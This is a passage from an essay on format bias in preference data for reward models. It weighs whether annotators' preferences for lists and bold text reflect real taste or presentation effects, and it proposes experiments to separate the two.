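The correction properly accounts for random errors, which hide part of any preference. But it cannot separate a preference that the screen created from one that people already had. Wu makes the same point about labels shaped by the question or context, whose errors have a structure that these methods do not model. A loss can remove a tilt only if someone specifies which feature the tilt favours and how large it is, or supplies data from which both can be estimated.

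### Taste or presentation

One objection to all of these corrections is that some of the preferences they remove are real. Lists can make instructions easier to follow, and bold text can help a reader find the answer. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' matched pairs, the human majority chose the structured version about 90% of the time, and correcting for structure made reward models agree with people less. A developer who removes such a preference overrules annotators on style, one of the things preference training is supposed to learn from them.

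Zhang and colleagues reply that even a genuine format preference can cause trouble, because a policy can change its formatting much more easily than it can improve its content. Preference collapse supports their argument, since it can turn a 60% preference for lists into a policy that nearly always writes them. A policy that wrote lists closer to 60% of the time would reflect people's preferences better than the uncorrected policy or one with no format preference.

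This reply justifies limiting a preference but not erasing it. Setting a target rate limits the preference more directly than correcting toward a 50% split in matched pairs. A target rate is still crude, because an average of 60% may combine recipes, which nearly everyone wants as lists, with condolence letters, which nobody wants as lists.

More votes of the same kind can't resolve the disagreement. Ferrara and colleagues conclude that the choice is normative and should involve the people it affects. That is true of whatever evidence can't settle, but experiments could settle a good deal first.

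The most useful test would vary how the task is presented to annotators. Suppose bold answers win 60% of matched pairs when the instructions mention formatting and 53% when they don't. The seven-point difference is a presentation effect, and about 790 pairs per version would be enough to detect it. The remaining three points above an even split could be taste, or an effect that both versions share. Bharadwaj and colleagues told annotators to pay attention to formatting, so their 90% figure for structure needs this test before anyone treats it as taste.

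The second presentation should resemble ordinary use. Users normally read one answer to their own question, on a screen that renders Markdown, while annotators compare two answers to someone else's question. Turning off the rendering would reveal an effect of bold text, but that effect isn't necessarily a distortion, because users see the bold text too. A preference that appears only when two answers are shown side by side is more likely to be a distortion, because users normally see only one.

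Developers could also test whether the feature helps by randomly giving readers either the formatted or the plain version and measuring how quickly and accurately they find a fact or carry out the instructions. If the formatted version helps readers, removing the preference for it would make the policy worse. If it wins votes only in side-by-side comparisons and readers do no better with it, there is little reason to reward it. People can also enjoy a style that has no practical benefit. In that case, developers could tell them that the two versions have the same content and ask again, which would at least show whether they still prefer that style.
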